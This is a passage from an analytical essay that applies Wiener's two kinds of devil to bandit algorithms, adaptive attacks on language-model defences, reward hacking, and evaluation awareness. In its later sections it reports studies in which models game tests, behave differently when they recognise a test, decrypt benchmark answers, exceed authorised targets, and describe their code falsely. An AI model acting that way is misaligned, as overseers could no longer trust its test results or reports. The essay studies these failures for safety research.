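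Leaving aside constant factors, regret after a million rounds is about 14 if it grows as log *T* and 1,000 if it grows as the square root of *T*. Going from ten thousand rounds to a million raises log *T* by half and the square root tenfold. Even so, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is only a thousandth of a unit per round, so the cautious gambler does well in the long run. The difference is not due entirely to malice, because the log *T* result assumes a fixed gap between the best machine and the rest. If the gap can be as small as we like for each *T*, random machines can also cause a regret of order square root of *T*.

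The gambler may not have to decide which kind of machine he faces. Bubeck and Slivkins, in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2012), described an algorithm that starts by assuming random payouts, keeps checking whether the results fit, and switches to the cautious strategy if they don't. Its regret is of order (log *T*)² on random machines and close to the square root of *T* on adversarial ones. Zimmert and Seldin later achieved the best rate in both cases, up to constant factors, with a single method that needs no such check. This weakens Wiener's case considerably, because he assumed that preparing for an enemy wastes effort when there isn't one.

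But the usual version of these guarantees assumes an adversary who fixes all the payouts before the first round. The payouts can follow any pattern, but unlike Wiener's bluffer, he can't respond to what the gambler does. Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with regret of order log *T* on random machines cannot also keep its expected regret near the square root of *T* against an adversary who can respond. Roughly, such an algorithm tries the inferior machine so rarely that an opponent watching it can improve that machine undetected.

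Regret also becomes a misleading measure. Suppose the adversary makes every machine pay nothing for the rest of the game if the gambler's first choice is machine A, and one unit per round if it is B. A gambler who starts with A wins nothing in the next 999 rounds, yet he has almost no regret, because no other machine would have paid in those rounds either. Had he started with B, he would have won 999. In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed comparing his winnings with what he would have won by playing differently from the start. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee small regret of this kind against an adversary with unlimited memory, because one early mistake can decide the result, as it can in Wiener's chess games.

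### Fixed tests and attackers who know the defence

Machine learning normally starts from the Augustinian assumption that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the two that can arise without anyone intending it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In 2019, Recht and colleagues measured a mild case by collecting new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that had done best on the old photographs still tended to do best on the new ones, so the old test remained a good guide for choosing a model.

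An attacker searches for inputs that a model gets wrong, so the model's average error rate is a poor guide to his chance of success. Suppose a filter stops 99% of a fixed collection of attacks. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. His chance is higher if he learns from his failures or knows how the filter works. The collection also contains only attacks that people devised before they had seen this defence, and developers may have adjusted the defence until it stopped those attacks.

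The early examples came from image classifiers. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences from a single conference. They got past six completely and a seventh partly by designing attacks for each one.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested twelve recent defences, which used methods such as special prompts, further training and separate filters. Some are supposed to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and others to stop a model from obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document or web page. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and worked hard to improve them, and they succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the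 time. They also ran a contest with a $20,000 prize fund and more than 500 participants, and the participants defeated all the defences.

The two kinds of test differ in the attacker's effort as well as knowledge, so the jump from near zero to above 90% can't be attributed to knowledge of the defence alone. This hardly matters to a developer, since a determined attacker will know the defence and put in the effort. A defence that fails the harder test may still be worth having if it stops careless attackers or makes success harder, but its developer can't cite the near-zero figure as evidence that it stops determined ones.

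Surviving an adaptive test is better evidence, but it shows only that particular people failed with the resources they had. If the 500 contestants had failed, the developers would have known only that those 500 found no way in before the contest closed.

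## AI systems in training and under test: nature or opponent?

The attackers who broke the twelve defences were people. A developer also has to ask whether an AI system could itself be a Manichaean devil. Wiener came close to this question in two books but did not say which devil a learning machine resembles.

### The monkey's paw, the djinnee and the checkers player

In chapter X of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener compares decision-making machines to magical things in stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a dried paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener likens a machine that cannot learn to the paw, because it follows its instructions literally. He compares one that learns to the djinnee in the fisherman's bottle, because it need not make decisions that we would have made or would accept.

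Wiener advises people to examine the laws of a machine's action before they let it decide how they should behave. This is good advice for the monkey's paw, which will follow the same laws tomorrow, but it helps less with the djinnee, which can learn. Wiener warned that a chess machine that can learn, and doesn't have the rules of chess built in as fixed constraints, "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else.

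Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, imagined a machine that would govern states by treating politics as a game. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, and that the real danger was that some people would use it to control the rest.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener asks whether God can play "a significant game with his own creature", as he seems to do with the Devil in the Book of Job, and whether a lesser creator can do the same. His evidence is a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Such a program scores each legal move by weighing factors like the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, then plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a weak point has found it "for all time". Samuel's program also reviewed finished games and adjusted its weights to favour positions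 that had led to wins, so a trick that worked one day could fail the next. After a day or so of these adjustments, it beat Samuel rather consistently, until he had studied and practised enough to win again.

The fixed program is Augustinian. A trick stops working against the learning program because someone has used it, which Wiener elsewhere says happens only with the Manichaean devil. But the program had no malice toward Samuel, and he could have read its weights at any time.

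By 1964 Wiener also expected learning machines to follow instructions as literally as the monkey's paw grants wishes. A machine that learns to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. He says fail-safe devices help against a danger that engineers already understand but are of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

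Writers on AI don't seem to have applied the two devils to it by name. Elkus (2019) comes closest, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*. He takes from Wiener the idea that a demon that adapts like a game player is more dangerous than one that lashes out at random, and that it can adapt mechanically, without conscious thought. He complains that later writers have turned this demon into an all-powerful one that no precaution could stop, and compares them to campers fighting their own shadows on the side of a tent, which is very close to Wiener's complaint about shadow-boxing with ghosts. The other arguments below are similar to Wiener's but don't use his terms.

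### Sorting the failures

Wiener's Manichaean devil hides his policy, changes it when somebody discovers it, and does both on purpose. Three kinds of AI failure differ in which of these traits they have.

| What goes wrong | Does it hide its policy? | Does it change when discovered? | Is that on purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developers made a mistake in the goal or the data | No | No | No |
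| Training rewards a loophole in the score | No | Yes, after each repair and retraining | No |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | In effect, yes | Not until someone retrains it | Disputed |

A mistake in the training data can be very hard to find. If a hospital's records wrongly label some tumours as harmless, a model trained on them will repeat the error, and its developers may not notice for years. But once they correct the labels and retrain the model, that error does not come back in a new form.

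Volkswagen's diesel cars, which became a scandal in 2015, help explain the "no" in the middle of the last row. Their software recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. It hid how the cars behaved on the road, but it followed one fixed rule and could not change that rule when outsiders worked it out. The purpose belonged to the people who wrote the software. A language model is similar once its developers stop adjusting its weights, the numbers that training sets. Its answer may depend on a hint that it is under test, but the rule connecting the hint to the answer does not change. This helps testers, who can run the same model a thousand times with small changes to the scenario. Unless they give it a memory, it learns nothing from one run to the next.

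### Choosing the best of ten thousand

Loopholes are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975 about British monetary policy, where banks and borrowers could react to the government's targets. Training an AI system can produce the same result even when nobody reacts to the target.

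Suppose a developer generates programs at random and keeps the one that gets the highest score from an automatic grader. Most programs are worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the grader scores each at its true value. But one program in 1,000 happens to exploit a bug in the grader, so it scores 100 even though it is worth nothing.

| Candidates generated | Chance that the winner exploits the bug | Winner's average score | Winner's average true worth |
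| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 91 | 90 |
| 100 | 10% | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 100 | 0 |

The grader scores 999 programs in 1,000 correctly, so a developer who checked a few dozen at random would probably find no errors. Moderate selection is useful, but harder selection keeps raising the score after the true worth of the selected programs has started to fall. A developer who watches only the score will see steady improvement.

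Repairs help less than one might expect. If the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from ten separate bugs, each exploited by one program in 10,000, repairing nine still leaves a 63% chance that the best of 10,000 candidates exploits the tenth. The developer would see a new trick after each repair, much as doctors see a germ return after each new drug. But unlike an enemy, the process does not create new bugs in response to repairs, so repairing the tenth without adding another ends the problem.

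In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Because training builds on partial successes, it can reach a loophole in far fewer attempts than selecting the best of a set of random candidates would take. But it can miss a loophole altogether if no attempt comes near it.

### Does training have an adversary?

People working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, disagree about whether this resembles computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that it does in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs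 a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. The philanthropist concludes that the difficulty is having a clever enemy. The expert calls this almost right, but says that "the optimization part" matters more than the adversary, because any process that selects strongly for unusual states will reach some that the designer never imagined.

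Yudkowsky therefore drops intention from Wiener's list. The table of candidate programs supports him, because the program with the bug is selected even though no one in that example wants to deceive the developer.

His remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions rather than block more attacks. A merely paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key. A better one stores only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can check but cannot unscramble, so security no longer depends on keeping a key hidden. Similarly, developers should build an AI system to suspend itself after a set amount of self-improvement until a programmer has checked the result, rather than guess how much it could improve overnight.

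Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that training has no intelligent opponent looking for flaws. He argued that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt, but a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, will not adapt to defeat it. In Wiener's terms, Pope treats training as an Augustinian devil, whose policy does not change when discovered.

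Pope and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different percentages. If 99% is the chance that a whole training run ends well, Pope is right, and repeating the run doesn't make the technique worse. If it is the share of actions that a grader judges correctly, strong selection can fill the results with actions from the misjudged 1%, even without an enemy. So it matters which 99% a technique offers, and most evidence about graders concerns the second.

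Pope also argues that neural networks are unlike anything in security. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a network and lose little performance, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. This shows only that networks tolerate arbitrary changes. The program in Yudkowsky's example also tolerates random inputs, and its weakness appears only when some process selects for inputs that trigger it.

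An attacker, however, looks for faults that do harm, while training favours faults that raise the score and does not favour a harmful fault that fails to raise it. The comparison with security is therefore overstated if it treats training as hostile to everything the developer cares about. Developers have reason to guard the grader as they would a password file, but less reason to suspect every other part of the system.

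Pope concedes that users attack deployed models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. However, he says such an AI "does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to spoil the research meant to prevent it. This is convincing for a system that doesn't yet exist, but less convincing for one halfway through a long training run, which may by then be able to reason about the training.

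Both men would rather not have an opponent. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes that the operators and an advanced AI should by design never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, its designers should first think about how to make it want the switch to exist, and only later about guards. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* puts the rule in terms of search. Designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. They should run a system's search only if they have made the system safe enough that they don't mind what it finds. Ensuring that a dangerous search finds nothing is only the second line of defence.

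In Wiener's terms, the principle is that designers should build a system with nothing to hide and no reason to change course when they study it. Pope wants much the same, and says that Yudkowsky does too but thinks it is much harder to achieve. The principle doesn't include a way to check whether designers have succeeded, and a system that hides things well may give the same answers in a test as one with nothing to hide.

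### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It became a practical problem for the laboratories in autumn 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told the researchers so. According to Anthropic's report on its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), the company withheld the full results of tests in which the model had the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 had shown awareness of being tested in all three scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour.

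The ability has since spread. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost none of it to near the American level in a few months. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, when tested on finding obscure facts on the web, sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. That looks more like a loophole than a disguise, since the model got the score without doing the work.

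A model's output doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test, so laboratories also examine its internal activity. Anthropic found that it could largely distinguish tests from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's internal states, but that the difference had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a definite choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

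These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% would include both cases where the model chose to be more careful and cases where it chose to play along with an obviously fictional story.

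In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting shortcut and counted how often they took it. The test was run with and without an opening line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 with that line would underestimate its cheating without the line nearly fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

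OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable decisions from real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation did not change its results significantly. Telling it the true purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them in the other.

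A model that put on good behaviour for its examiners should behave better in tests, so these results count against concealment as a general explanation. They also suggest that Fable 5.2 may have read the added line in peralice's experiment as an instruction not to cheat. The line mentioned a benchmark, but it also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the examiner wants. Varying the two parts of the line separately could tell these explanations apart.

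In several runs that at first looked honest, peralice found better evidence of concealment. Fable 5.2 had described its solution with numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid what the code was doing. This account was false whatever the model believed about being tested. But training that rewards good-looking reports can also produce false accounts, so even this doesn't establish that the model meant to conceal anything.

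A model's written reasoning may not reveal its intent. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario itself, and says that it may be hard to classify as an end in itself or a means to something else. The written reasoning also may not drive the model's behaviour. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed sentences about being tested in the middle of a model's reasoning, with limited effect on what the model did. Like Wiener's hysterical patient, a model can respond to its examiner without anyone being able to say that it meant to.

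Developers have to interpret good results with this in mind. One test gave models a difficult or impossible task and measured how often they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may be better behaved, but it may also have recognised the test, or its training may have covered similar cases without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a more direct check, but it works only for situations that have already occurred in real use.

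Successive models can change in a way that a single model cannot, because researchers' descriptions of their tests end up in the text from which later models learn, over a year or two. Four days before the release of Fable 5.2, peralice published a post saying that models often go on cheating when it is obvious that they are under test. The post can't have caused the change, since four days is too short to train such a model. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering details of particular tests, training environments and oversight methods out of training text. Cam admits that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. The filter would also hinder safety research if it kept those details from models that help with it.
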